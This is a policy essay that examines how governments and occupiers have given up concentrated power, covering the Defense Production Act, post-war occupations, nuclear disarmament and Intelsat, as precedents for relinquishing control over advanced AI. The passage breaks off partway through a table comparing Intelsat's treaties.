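The surviving parts of the Defense Production Act let the president make companies accept government contracts and fill them before other orders. The president can also fund new production through loans, purchases and subsidies. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, a critical essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that presidents of both parties have stretched the meaning of national defence to turn a wartime mobilisation law into a general economic tool. The record supports much of this. Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) lists uses for vaccines, munitions, clean energy, minerals and natural gas. CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* (2026) reported that the Trump administration turned to the Act in October 2026 to increase fuel refining. Congress has provided at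 least $13.1 billion for the Act since the 2020 budget year, and the Pentagon asked for about $30.4 billion for 2027 alone.

Extending the Defense Production Act has become a formality that Congress adds to other bills. Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) records that in November 2025 the Act was extended to 30 January 2026. The annual defence bill then moved the end date to 30 September 2026, and a stopgap funding law moved it to 11 December. The relevant section of that law, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), is a single sentence that replaces one date with another. The House passed the whole package 370 to 48, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026), with no separate vote on the Act.

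At the start of December, the Act therefore had days left to run. Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, reported that Congress would most likely fund the government with another stopgap lasting until February or March, and it could easily extend the Act in the same way. A few provisions never expire, including one that lets the president block foreign takeovers of American companies. Another forbids wage and price controls under the Act unless Congress approves them first, so this limit on the president is permanent even though most of the Act's powers are temporary.

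Presidents have already applied the Defense Production Act to AI. In October 2023 Joe Biden used it to collect information from industry, requiring developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government (Boak 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. The Pentagon went further in February 2026, when it threatened to use the Act to compel Anthropic in a dispute over the military use of its models. *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (Grantham-Philips 2026) describes the company's ethical concerns about unchecked government use of AI.

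Neither use would have centralized AI development. But the power to put government orders first could give a national project the first claim on chips and data centres, and leave its competitors short of both without anyone taking them over. A bill to renew the Act until 2031, as introduced, would let the president use that power only to address a declared national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would also stop the government from controlling the general civilian distribution of any material for more than a year, though the president could add up to 180 days by personally reporting to Congress that national defence required it.

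Eighteen months would be a strict limit for controls on steel, but for AI chips it might be long enough for a project to gain a lead that its rivals could never close. The president would also declare the national emergency, and dozens of those are already in force. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April, but no senator had introduced a matching one by mid-August.

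## Military occupations and international administrations that handed back government

American railroad owners and British miners could vote, sue or strike against the governments that controlled their industries. People in a defeated and occupied country can usually do none of these things, and they have no army left to drive the occupier out. An occupying power therefore leaves only if it decides to, much like an AI holder with a decisive strategic advantage. Most occupiers have nevertheless left. *Occupational Hazards* (Edelstein, 2004) lists 24 military occupations that began in 1815 or later, excluding four recent ones that were still under way. Twenty-three of the 24 had ended by the time it was written, fourteen of them within about ten years.

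### Japan and Okinawa

The United States occupied Japan in 1945 with about 450,000 troops, and American leaders expected to stay for two or three years. They kept the emperor and ruled through the existing ministries, so Japan had a working civil service throughout. General Douglas MacArthur, who ran the occupation, called for a peace treaty in March 1947, but American military chiefs opposed an early one because they wanted to keep their bases. Japan regained its sovereignty on 28 April 1952. A security treaty that took effect the same day let American troops stay, and Japan could not end it alone.

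The peace treaty also left Okinawa and the islands around it under American rule. In 1957 President Dwight Eisenhower told Japan's prime minister that this would continue as long as "conditions of threat and tension" existed in the Far East. Only the United States would judge when those conditions had ended. They had not ended when it returned the islands on 15 May 1972, as the Vietnam War was still going on.

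By then Japan had more leverage. Starting in 1970, either country could withdraw from their revised security treaty with a year's notice, so a Japanese government could put every American base in the country at risk. In 1968 Okinawans had also elected a chief executive who campaigned for a return to Japan. The United States gave up governing the islands but kept the bases. Okinawa has about 0.6 per cent of Japan's land but about 70 per cent of the land used exclusively by American forces in Japan.

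### West Germany, in stages

The United States, Britain and France let West Germans form a government in 1949, but kept control of its foreign policy, foreign trade and disarmament. They could take back full authority if they thought their security or German democracy required it. They allowed a German foreign ministry in 1951 and ended the occupation on 5 May 1955. West Germany joined NATO within days, and the allied troops stayed.

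Even then the three powers kept some rights, including the right to act to protect their troops in an emergency until German law gave German authorities similar powers. West Germany's parliament passed such a law in 1968, against large protests, and the allied right lapsed. That condition is a good model because the successor could meet it by its own decision and everyone could see that it had. But under agreements made at the time, the allies could still ask German agencies to intercept letters and phone calls, until Germany cancelled those agreements in 2013.

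The three powers and the Soviet Union also kept their rights over Berlin and over Germany as a whole until 15 March 1991, when the treaty that accompanied reunification came into force. Whoever holds central control over AI could likewise return only part of it, for example by handing over an AI project's offices and staff while keeping its largest data centres.

West Germany and Austria both paid the Soviet Union to withdraw its troops. West Germany agreed in 1990 to give it 12 billion marks and an interest-free loan of 3 billion, much of it to house the returning soldiers. Under a bargain made in 1955, the four armies occupying Austria all left that year, Austria became neutral, and over the next six years it gave the Soviet Union goods worth $150 million for the businesses the Soviets had seized.

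The Austrians kept paying after the Soviet army left, probably in part because that army was in neighboring Hungary. An AI holder that had really given up its power would have no comparable way to enforce payment.

### Edelstein's comparison of 24 occupations

Edelstein counts a case as an occupation only if the occupier meant from the start to leave, though it need not have set a date. He excludes annexations, colonies and wartime occupations such as Germany's in France. He also excludes United Nations administrations, which he thinks local people are more likely to welcome. He defines a successful occupation as one that secures the occupier's interests well after it ends and achieves enough to justify its cost. Of the 24 occupations he counts, seven succeeded, four had mixed results and thirteen failed. Six of the seven successes began around the end of the Second World War.

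He explains these results with three factors: whether the population needed help to rebuild, whether both sides feared the same outside enemy, and whether the occupier could convince people that it would leave. The table sorts his cases by the last two.

| | Both sides feared the same outside enemy | They did not |
|---|---|---|
| Promise to leave was at least partly credible | 6 of 6 succeeded | 1 of 6 succeeded |
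| Promise to leave was not credible | 0 of 1 succeeded | 0 of 11 succeeded |

No occupation succeeded unless people could at least partly believe that it would end. Without a common enemy, though, a believable promise was rarely enough. There are few cases, and the six successes in the first cell all date from the late 1940s, so something else about that period may explain them. Edelstein also had to judge how credible each promise was, and he acknowledges that a successful occupation makes its promises more believable.

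His definition of success does not depend on whether power returned to the people governed. He counts the Soviet occupation of North Korea as a success because the country stayed in the communist bloc, although the Soviets had handed it to a dictator. He counts the Soviet occupation of eastern Austria as a failure and considers the Soviet promise to leave not credible, although the Soviets did leave.

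The figure of 23 out of 24 is probably too encouraging as well. Edelstein has to judge whether each occupier originally meant to leave, and that is easier to believe of occupiers that did leave. He excludes the Soviet Union's control of eastern Europe, which lasted until 1989. His list also omits Bosnia, which Austria-Hungary annexed in 1908 after assuring the Ottoman government in 1878 that its occupation would be provisional.

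### Why strong occupiers left

Large occupations were expensive and fairly short. Edelstein lists nine that used 100,000 troops or more, and none lasted longer than twelve years. Britain invaded Egypt in 1882 with about 30,000 troops and later held it with fewer than 10,000. British governments declared nearly 120 times between 1882 and 1907 that they intended to leave, but they did not agree to withdraw their last troops until 1954. The comparison is rough because small territories need fewer soldiers. But Egypt is the more worrying precedent for AI, because a central project would need few people to run it and could make a great deal of money.

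A common enemy, the Soviet Union, gave the United States a reason to want strong successor governments in Japan and Germany. At first it meant to limit both countries' industry, but once the Cold War began, it wanted them as allies and encouraged them to rebuild. Many Japanese and Germans accepted the American presence because they too saw the Soviet Union as a threat. Shigeru Yoshida, Japan's prime minister for most of the occupation, wrote that MacArthur deserved gratitude for keeping Soviet forces out of the northern island of Hokkaido.

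The same enemy also delayed Okinawa's return to Japan, because it made the bases there more valuable. A government racing China to build superintelligence might likewise want strong allies and share some control with them, but it would no longer need those allies if it won a decisive strategic advantage.

Having a successor at work before the handover also helped. In Italy, the Allies gave Italians control of the south in stages as the front moved north, provided that the Italians cooperated. Each transfer was evidence that the next would follow. In Iraq, by contrast, the American-led occupation authority dissolved the Iraqi army in May 2003, and the government that took over a year later depended on foreign troops.

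### Leaving on a date

Edelstein argues that withdrawal deadlines usually fail in one of two ways. If the occupier loses nothing by missing the date, people have little reason to believe it. If they do believe it, the occupier's opponents can wait for the occupier to leave. NATO's force in Bosnia was supposed to stay for twelve months from December 1995, and one assessment he quotes found that the schedule encouraged former enemies to prepare for the next battle. Foreign troops are still there. The UN Security Council unanimously renewed the European force's mandate for another year in October, according to Sarajevo Times' *EUFOR Mandate in BiH unanimously extended for the next 12 Months* (2026).

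The occupiers of Iraq first made the return of sovereignty depend on conditions, then set a date for it. In September 2003 Paul Bremer, the American who ran the Coalition Provisional Authority, published a plan under which Iraqis would write a constitution and hold elections before they regained sovereignty. Attacks on American troops were increasing, and the leading Shia cleric, Ali al-Sistani, insisted that elected Iraqis write the constitution. In November the Americans chose 30 June 2004 as the date for the handover instead.

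The authority closed two days early. The day before, Bremer had signed an order that kept foreign troops and contractors immune from Iraqi courts. About 150,000 foreign troops remained, so Edelstein judged that the occupation continued in practice. American troops did leave by a second deadline, the end of 2011. Some American officials wanted to keep a few thousand there, but Iraqi leaders would not have parliament renew the troops' immunity. By then the Iraqi government could make staying unattractive to the Americans, which had been much harder for Iraqis to do under Bremer's authority.

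In June 2014 the Islamic State, a jihadist group, captured Mosul while much of the Iraqi army fled, and American troops returned to Iraq. If they had stayed longer in the first place, they might have prevented the city's capture, though the prime minister's sectarian appointments had also weakened the army.

East Timor had a similar relapse under much friendlier administrators. Its people voted for independence from Indonesia in August 1999, and militias then destroyed most of the country's buildings. The Security Council gave a UN administrator full power to make laws and govern. Timorese voters elected an assembly in 2001, and the UN handed over to an independent government on 20 May 2002. In 2006, a year after the last peacekeepers had left, a dispute in the new army turned into street fighting, and about 150,000 people fled their homes. Australian-led troops returned, and a new UN mission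 stayed until the end of 2012. The early handover did harm, but it was not a disaster, since the country has remained a democracy.

Cuba shows how a right to return can lead to a second occupation. Before the war with Spain in 1898, Congress formally disclaimed any intention to rule the island permanently, and the American military government left after four years. But the terms of its departure let the United States intervene again if order broke down. According to Edelstein, this gave the losing side in Cuba's 1905 elections a reason to cause disorder, and the Americans returned in 1906. They also obtained a naval base at Guantánamo Bay, which they still hold because the lease ends only if both governments agree or the Americans leave.

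Whoever held temporary control over AI could reasonably ask for a right to return in case its successor allowed the release of a dangerous model. But that right would be dangerous, because the former holder could use it only by remaining more powerful than the successor.

### Leaving on conditions

Unlike Iraq's supervisors, Bosnia's postponed the end of their control. The 1995 peace agreement created a High Representative to oversee its civilian side, and diplomats expected the office to be short-lived. At a meeting in Bonn in 1997, the Peace Implementation Council, a group of governments and international organisations, backed the High Representative's power to impose laws and dismiss officials. In 2006 the council's steering board planned to close the office by June 2007. But the board still had to confirm the closure, and in February 2007 it declined to, according to *Maintaining Progress*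 (2007), a statement from the Office of the High Representative. It moved the target to June 2008, over Russia's dissent.

In February 2008 the board gave up on dates. The PIC Steering Board's *Declaration by the Steering Board of the Peace Implementation Council* (2008) set five objectives that Bosnia's authorities had to meet first:

- a lasting division of state property between the central government and other levels
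- a settlement of who owns military property
- completion of the arrangements for Brčko, a district that both halves of the country had claimed
- stable public finances
- firmer rule of law.

The board added two conditions. Bosnia had to sign an association agreement with the European Union, which it did that June, and the board had to give a "positive assessment" of the situation, based on full compliance with the peace agreement. The second condition meant the board could keep the office open even if Bosnia achieved everything else.

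The unmet objectives have so far kept the office open. Leaders of Republika Srpska, the mainly Serb half of Bosnia, want the office gone, but they also claim state property for their own government. Sarajevo Times' *Crishock after the PIC Session* (2026) reported on 2 December that the acting High Representative, Louis Crishock, insists only the central state can settle the question. Parties that see the office as protection against secession have little reason to compromise. Because the board made closure depend on an agreement between these politicians, each side can prevent it.

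The office has not had a permanent head since July. Christian Schmidt announced his resignation in May, and in June the board failed to agree on a successor, according to Xinhua's *International body fails to agree on new BiH High Representative* (2026). Crishock, an American diplomat, took over on 1 July. The board had hoped to fill the post by 14 July, but Federalna's *Počelo dvodnevno zasjedanje Upravnog odbora PIC-a* (2026) reported on 1 December that the post still had no permanent appointee and that the 2008 objectives and conditions still applied. The United States and Italy support an Italian candidate, while France, Germany and Britain support a French one, according to Slobodna Bosna's *SARAJEVO U CENTRU DIPLOMATSKE BITKE* (2026). The board chose neither when it met on 1 and 2 December.

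None of these governments seems to gain much from keeping the office. In July, Dnevnik.ba's *Europa i Amerika žele zatvaranje OHR-a* (2026) reported that the EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, had said that the EU, like the United States, wants it closed. Russia also wants it closed, and denies that Bosnia currently has a High Representative (Federalna, *Ambasada Rusije u BiH*, 2026). But in October Crishock warned the UN that Republika Srpska's policies could lead to the country's de facto break-up, according to Sarajevo Times' *Crishock in UN Report* (2026). Governments that closed the office after such a warning could expect to be blamed for any violence that followed.

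Klix.ba's *Britanski lord predlaže kako zatvoriti OHR* (2026) reported that Christopher Geidt, a member of the British House of Lords, has proposed appointing a last High Representative with one task and a clear deadline. This is more promising than a date alone or a long list of conditions. The plan would still need a rule for what happens if the task is unfinished at the deadline, and the same rule would matter in any agreement on when an AI emergency is over.

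### Kosovo's disputed successor

The UN began governing Kosovo in June 1999, after NATO's bombing campaign forced Serbian troops out. The Security Council set up the mission for twelve months, "to continue thereafter unless the Security Council decides otherwise". The mission therefore continues by default, the reverse of a sunset clause, and any of the five permanent members can veto a decision to end it.

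The resolution also reaffirmed Yugoslavia's territorial integrity, promised Kosovo substantial self-government, and left the final settlement for later. For some years the UN told Kosovo's leaders to meet standards of good government before anyone discussed the territory's status. It largely dropped this condition after riots in March 2004 made it clear that the delay was itself a source of unrest. Talks on a settlement failed, and Kosovo declared independence on 17 February 2008. The United States and most EU members recognised it, but Serbia, Russia, China and five EU members did not. The UN mission could therefore neither formally hand over to the new state nor close. It was still there in 2025, long after Kosovo's own government had taken over nearly all of its work.

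A second group of supervisors did leave. In 2008, governments that had recognised Kosovo appointed a civilian representative who could annul its laws and dismiss its officials, much as in Bosnia. They ended his mandate in September 2012, after Kosovo's parliament had passed the laws and constitutional changes they required. Kosovo's leaders wanted those changes in order to gain full independence, and the supervisors already agreed on who would govern after them.

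The international AI project MacAskill describes would hand over control to whatever body its members agreed on. If the members disagreed, as the Security Council did over Kosovo, the project could keep control of superintelligence without anyone having decided that it should.

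## Nuclear weapons: the American monopoly and the arsenals that were given up

From July 1945 to August 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. In June 1946 it offered to give them up to an international body once a system of control was working, which makes this case the closest precedent for a temporary monopoly on a dangerous technology. No agreement followed, and the monopoly ended when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb. Four countries have since given up nuclear weapons on their territory, but none of them was a leading nuclear power.

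### The American offer, stage by stage

The offer began as a report by five consultants to the State Department. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, who ran a federal dam and electricity agency, and their physicist was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would go far beyond inspection, controlling the world's uranium and thorium and running every dangerous plant itself. Governments would have no lawful reason to operate such a plant, so anyone caught running one would plainly be cheating. People usually call it the Acheson–Lilienthal report, because Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, led the committee that commissioned it.

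The Authority would spread its plants among many countries. The consultants estimated that a government that seized the plants on its own soil would need about a year to make enough bombs to be a serious threat, and other countries could arm during that year. The final arrangement therefore depended on a year's warning more than on trust. With advanced AI, there might be no such warning, because someone who seized a data centre with the model weights in it could run the model the same day.

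The transition would have gone roughly as follows.

| Stage | What the Authority would take over | What the United States would disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | Nothing | Enough theory for others to judge the plan |
| Founding of the Authority | Uranium and thorium supplies everywhere | Most of the remaining science |
| Industrial production | The plants that made bomb material | Engineering know-how |
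| Explosives | Weapons research | How to build a bomb |

The report set no date for the United States to give up its bombs, so the table has no row for it. In a covering letter, Acheson's committee wrote that the plan required the United States to stop making bombs "at some stage", but not at the outset or at any specific time. The American government would decide when, based on the world situation.

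According to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for Congress, the consultants had not wanted to write about stages for giving up the bomb because they feared that a schedule built on distrust would make the plan look American-made. Acheson's committee insisted that they include them. One member, the science administrator Vannevar Bush, pointed out that the United States had sent most of its army home and the Soviet Union had not, so giving up the bomb in one step would leave the Soviets stronger. The finished *Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, reprinted by Atomic Archive, reassured Americans that the plants would still be in the United States if the plan collapsed halfway.

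President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, who had closed the War Industries Board so quickly in 1918, to present the plan to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) added swift punishment for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock once an "adequate system for control" was in effective operation and the punishments were in place. Baruch did not define "adequate". The commission's majority later proposed that the commission decide when each stage was complete. Washington would then not have made that judgement alone, but ten of the twelve members backed the American plan, and the Soviet Union had little reason to regard them as neutral.

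### The Soviet objection and counterproposal

Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, argued that the Soviet Union had two cards: the Americans did not know how far its research had got or how much uranium it had. The plan, he said, asked it to show both cards first, after which the United States would decide whether to continue the game. *Pravda* asked why the Americans could go on making bombs through most of the transition. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call this arrangement a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could abandon the process partway without losing much. The Soviet Union could not make the locations of its uranium mines secret again after revealing them, and an enemy could use that information to bomb the mines.

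The United States would also have given up some secrets early on. Acheson's committee estimated that the disclosures needed for the talks alone might shorten the five years a well-equipped rival would need to build a bomb by as much as a year. But that was a small loss for a country that would still have the only bombs. The United States exploded two of them in tests at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, within weeks of Baruch's speech.

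Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, presented a counterproposal on 19 June. Governments would first sign a convention against making or using atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months. Committees would then work out how to check compliance. The proposal set a firm date for disarmament, which the American plan lacked, but Wu notes that even the Soviets acknowledged that nothing could guarantee a second agreement to set up controls. Destroying a bomb's mechanism would also leave its uranium or plutonium, which is the hard part to make.

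Each government had proposed that the other give up its main advantage first. The Soviet position softened a little over the year. In July Gromyko told a private meeting that the importance of inspection was "greatly exaggerated", according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*. Cables in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that in November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. But the two sides never agreed on when the United States would give up its bombs. On 31 December the commission approved a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto stopped it in the Security Council.

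### Was any deal possible?

Zaidi and Dafoe think Baruch's plan would have failed even with fewer obstacles. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, and did not want foreign inspectors in his country. Many American officials saw the bomb as a counterweight to the Soviet army, and by mid-1946 the administration was negotiating only for propaganda. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his.

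Wu is also pessimistic but identifies some missed chances. In 1947 the Soviet Union offered to let the control body decide by majority vote "in appropriate cases", and the Americans never found out which cases the Soviets meant. Some historians have speculated that Stalin might have accepted inspectors if Washington had recognised his control of eastern Europe.

The pessimists have the better evidence. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* describes a private conversation in October 1946 in which a Soviet diplomat told one of Baruch's aides that his government wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control. The aide concluded that even an immediate halt to American bomb-making would not persuade the Soviets to accept inspection. A fairer timetable would probably have failed too, though we can't be sure because nobody offered one.

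The United States could have tried to keep its monopoly by force. Several generals wanted to, and in 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed an ultimatum under which the Soviet Union would accept the Baruch Plan or have its atomic plants bombed. But the public was tired of war, and an attack would probably have led to a Soviet occupation of much of Europe. American officials also thought they had plenty of time, as estimates of when the Soviets would have a bomb ranged from five to 25 years. The United States had fewer than twenty bombs in 1947, which fell far short of a decisive strategic advantage, so its restraint is weak evidence of how a holder of such an advantage would behave.

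### The promise to Britain

Britain started work on a bomb before the United States did, then moved its scientists into the American Manhattan Project as a junior partner. It wanted to be sure of getting something in return. In September 1944, Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill initialled a secret note at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York. It promised full collaboration for military and commercial purposes after Japan's defeat, "unless and until terminated by joint agreement".

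Roosevelt died seven months later. His officials could not find the American copy and had to ask the British for a photocopy. Truman agreed in November 1945 to "full and effective cooperation", but in April 1946 he told the British that this covered only basic science and not help with building plants. According to Wu, the main reason Truman's government gave was that the United Nations Charter did not allow it to keep such an agreement secret. In August Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, which outlawed the cooperation Britain expected. Senator Brien McMahon, the Act's sponsor, later told Churchill that Congress would not have passed it in that form if it had known about the wartime agreements.

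Roosevelt may have meant to keep his promise to Britain, but he made it in secret and without Congress, so it did not bind the people in power when it came due, most of whom had never heard of it. By then Britain had contributed its scientists and had little left to withhold. It decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb and tested one in 1952. Close cooperation resumed in 1958, after Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb and the Soviet Union had launched the first satellite, when the Americans again had something to gain from a partner. A country lending chips or researchers to an American AI project would want its share set out in a public law or treaty before sending them.

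### From the army to a civilian agency

The same Act took the Manhattan Project away from the army. The scientists who had built the bomb had campaigned hard for this. The historian Barton Bernstein, whom Zaidi and Dafoe quote, judged that in 1946 the scientists put far more energy into winning civilian control at home than into analysing American plans for international control.

On 1 January 1947 a commission of five civilians, chaired by Lilienthal, took over the laboratories, the factories and more than 40,000 workers, most of whom worked for contractors. The commission did not break any of this up. The Act made the government the sole owner of uranium and plutonium fit for bombs. Companies could not own a reactor until 1954 or the fuel in it until 1964, and the government still owns the weapons plants and laboratories today. During the 1950s presidents moved most of the finished bombs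 back into military custody.

Civilian control mattered because it gave scientists and Congress more say, but it left the American monopoly intact. Similarly, if a defence ministry passed a national AI project to a civilian agency, governments and firms outside the project would have no more power over it than before.

### South Africa's six bombs

South Africa is the only country to have built nuclear weapons itself and then given them all up. By 1989 it had six and was working on a seventh. F. W. de Klerk became president that September and soon ordered an end to the programme. Technicians took the bombs apart in 1990 and 1991, and the country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 as a state without nuclear weapons. De Klerk first told the public about the bombs in March 1993.

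The danger that had justified South Africa's nuclear weapons was disappearing. Cuban troops were leaving Angola, where South Africa had fought them, and the Soviet Union was no longer arming South Africa's enemies. The bombs had become an obstacle to ending the country's isolation. De Klerk was also negotiating with the African National Congress, which was likely to win any free election, and some historians suspect that white officials did not want to leave it a nuclear arsenal. If so, they had a reason to destroy the weapons before handing over the state to a successor they distrusted.

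Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency had not seen South Africa dismantle its bombs, and the government had shredded the designs. They could still check whether it had declared all its enriched uranium, because enrichment leaves measurable evidence. They compared years of daily operating records from the enrichment plant with the uranium they found, and visited every site they asked to see. They found no sign that the declared stock was incomplete. They also watched workers seal two test shafts in the Kalahari Desert.

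An AI developer that claimed to have deleted a model would be harder to check, since a copy would fit on a few disks and making one would use up no material that inspectors could count. South Africa's disarmament was not quite complete, because the country kept the uranium from its bombs. In 2015 it reportedly still had around 220 kilograms, enough for several new bombs.

### The Soviet weapons outside Russia

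The collapse of the Soviet Union in December 1991 left long-range nuclear weapons in three new countries besides Russia. The military had moved the thousands of short-range ones to Russia by May 1992.

| Country | Long-range warheads in 1991 | Joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty | Last warhead left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | About 1,900 | December 1994 | June 1996 |
| Kazakhstan | About 1,400 | February 1994 | April 1995 |
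| Belarus | About 80 | July 1993 | November 1996 |

On paper, Ukraine had the third-largest nuclear arsenal, but Moscow had the launch codes and ran the command system. Ukraine controlled the bases, and many of their officers had sworn loyalty to it. Ukrainian engineers had designed some of the missiles, and some experts thought they could take over the launch system within a year or two. However, the warheads needed regular servicing from Russian factories, and the missiles had been built to reach America, not Moscow. Although Ukraine's government could not fire the weapons, it could refuse to let them leave, and it used that power to bargain.

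Under an agreement of January 1994, Russia would supply Ukraine's nuclear power stations with fuel containing 100 tonnes of low-enriched uranium over ten months, and Ukraine would send at least 200 warheads to Russia in the same period. The United States advanced Russia $60 million towards the fuel and promised Ukraine at least $175 million to help with dismantling. Russia also cancelled some of Ukraine's energy debts.

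In the Budapest Memorandum of 5 December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders, and not to use force or economic pressure against it. They also promised to ask the Security Council to act if anyone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons, and to consult if questions arose about the commitments. The Americans insisted on calling these "assurances", because a "guarantee" might have obliged them to fight. Kazakhstan and Belarus received similar documents.

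Russia seized Crimea in 2014. Ukraine asked for consultations under the memorandum, but Russia's foreign minister did not attend. In February 2022 Russia invaded the rest of the country and vetoed a Security Council resolution condemning the attack. The United States and Britain sent Ukraine large amounts of weapons and money, but the memorandum did not require them to.

Russia kept its promise to deliver fuel but broke its promise to respect Ukraine's borders. It delivered the fuel while warheads were still leaving Ukraine, so either side could have stopped if the other cheated. The promise about borders was meant to be permanent, and after June 1996 Ukraine had nothing left to withhold if Russia broke it. A swap in instalments avoids the problem of who goes first in a buyout, but it would not work for model weights, because a holder can copy them before handing them over.

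The political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in 1993 that Ukraine should keep a nuclear deterrent, because Russia would one day threaten it and no other country would fight to protect it. That was a good prediction. But Ukraine may never have had a usable deterrent to give up, because it would have had to seize control of the weapons with a hostile Russia next door, in the middle of an economic collapse and probably under Western sanctions.

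Strong states can also disregard such assurances without invading. When Belarus complained in 2013 that American sanctions broke the promise not to use economic pressure, the United States replied that the memorandum containing that promise was not legally binding. In 2023 Russia began moving nuclear weapons back into Belarus, with the Belarusian government's consent.

### The disarmament pledge in Article VI

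The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, allows only the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China to have nuclear weapons. The other parties promise not to acquire them. In return, Article VI commits all parties to negotiate in good faith on an early end to the arms race and on nuclear disarmament. Article VI has no deadline, and nobody has the power to rule that a party has broken it. In a non-binding opinion in 1996, the International Court of Justice said that states must bring such negotiations to a conclusion.

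Countries without nuclear weapons once had a way to press for more disarmament. The Non-Proliferation Treaty was due to run for 25 years, after which its members would vote on how long to extend it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely, and the nuclear powers promised, among other things, to finish a treaty banning all nuclear tests by 1996. They finished it on time, but it is still not in force. The United States and China have never ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

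The world had roughly 38,000 nuclear warheads when the treaty took effect and about 70,000 at the peak in 1986. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute counted 12,241 in January 2025, including retired warheads due to be dismantled.

| Country | Warheads, January 2025 |
|---|---|
| Russia | 5,459 |
| United States | 5,177 |
| China | 600 |
| France | 290 |
| Britain | 225 |
| India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea | 490 |

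A fall of more than four-fifths from the peak is a real achievement, but the United States and Russia mostly gave up weapons they no longer needed, and either could still destroy the other many times over. The trend has also weakened. China has more than doubled its arsenal since the mid-2010s, Britain raised the cap on its stockpile in 2021, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, expired in February 2026.

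### Why the leading powers kept theirs

South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons when it no longer had an enemy to deter, and Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus gave up ones they could not fire. All four countries also wanted trade and recognition that stronger states could withhold. A leading nuclear power, by contrast, has working weapons and a rival that also has them, and no outsider is strong enough to make it disarm.

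The last steps of disarmament are the most dangerous. If two rivals have 5,000 warheads each, one that secretly hides ten more gains almost nothing. But if both promise to go to zero and one secretly keeps ten, it can threaten any of the other's cities. Cheating therefore gives the greatest advantage when disarmament is nearly complete, so each side needs increasingly reliable inspections to keep disarming. In July 1946 Truman told Baruch that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure the rest of the world could not arm against it. No inspection system has yet made a leading nuclear power that sure. With AI, a cheater might need to hide only a single file, which would be most valuable after everyone else had deleted theirs.

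## The handover of Intelsat and of the internet's naming system

The United States kept its nuclear weapons, but it gave up control of two civilian technologies that it had dominated. In 1964 it promised its allies a new agreement on Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites, and they got one in 1973. In 1998 it announced that it would stop supervising the internet's system of names and addresses by 2000, but it did not stop until 2016.

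### Intelsat's interim treaty

The United States could have built the satellite network alone. It led the world in the technology, and COMSAT, a private company Congress created for the purpose in 1962, raised $200 million from investors. But the Soviet Union had put the first satellite and the first person into space, and President John F. Kennedy wanted a success that would impress poor countries as well as rich ones. The telephone company AT&T would probably have built a network mainly for calls between America and Europe if left to itself. In Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar present this history as a possible model for an international AGI project.

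European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, realised that they lacked the technology, and negotiated instead. American officials wanted a quick agreement on good terms, and expected to make promises about later arrangements in return. The treaty of August 1964 was therefore openly provisional.

Each country's votes depended on its expected use of the network, estimated from its telephone traffic. The annex to the treaty, printed in the UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), gives the United States 61 per cent, slightly more than the 60.1 per cent in MacAskill and Hadshar's account. Later members could together take at most 17 per cent, and the original members' shares would shrink in proportion. The American share could therefore never fall below 61 × 0.83 = 50.6 per cent, enough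 to win any ordinary vote alone.

Fourteen kinds of decision, including budgets and the type of satellite, needed the largest member's vote plus at least 12.5 points from other members. The largest member was the United States. Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5 points, so it also needed some European support. If 60 days passed without agreement, the additional points needed for the main decisions about building the network fell to 8.5, and the Europeans could no longer block them. In practice the members decided most questions unanimously.

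COMSAT, an American company, managed the network and also cast the American vote. But the treaty set a timetable for its own replacement. The governing committee had to report on permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969, the United States had to call a conference within three months of the report, and the members would aim to have a new treaty in force by 1 January 1970. The new treaty was to give every member a chance to help set general policy.

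The United States could have delayed the handover. The interim treaty stayed in force until a new one replaced it, so failed talks would have left the American majority in place. The new treaty also needed the support of members holding two-thirds of the shares, and they could not reach that threshold without the United States.

### The permanent treaty and privatization

The conference opened in February 1969, on schedule. Japan and Australia proposed a compromise in 1970, and governments agreed on a text in May 1971. The agreement took effect on 12 February 1973, three years after the target date. The table compares the two treaties. The text of the second comes from the United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981).

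| | Interim treaty, 1964 | Permanent treaty, 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| American vote | 61%, never below 50.6% | At most 40%, however much it used the network |
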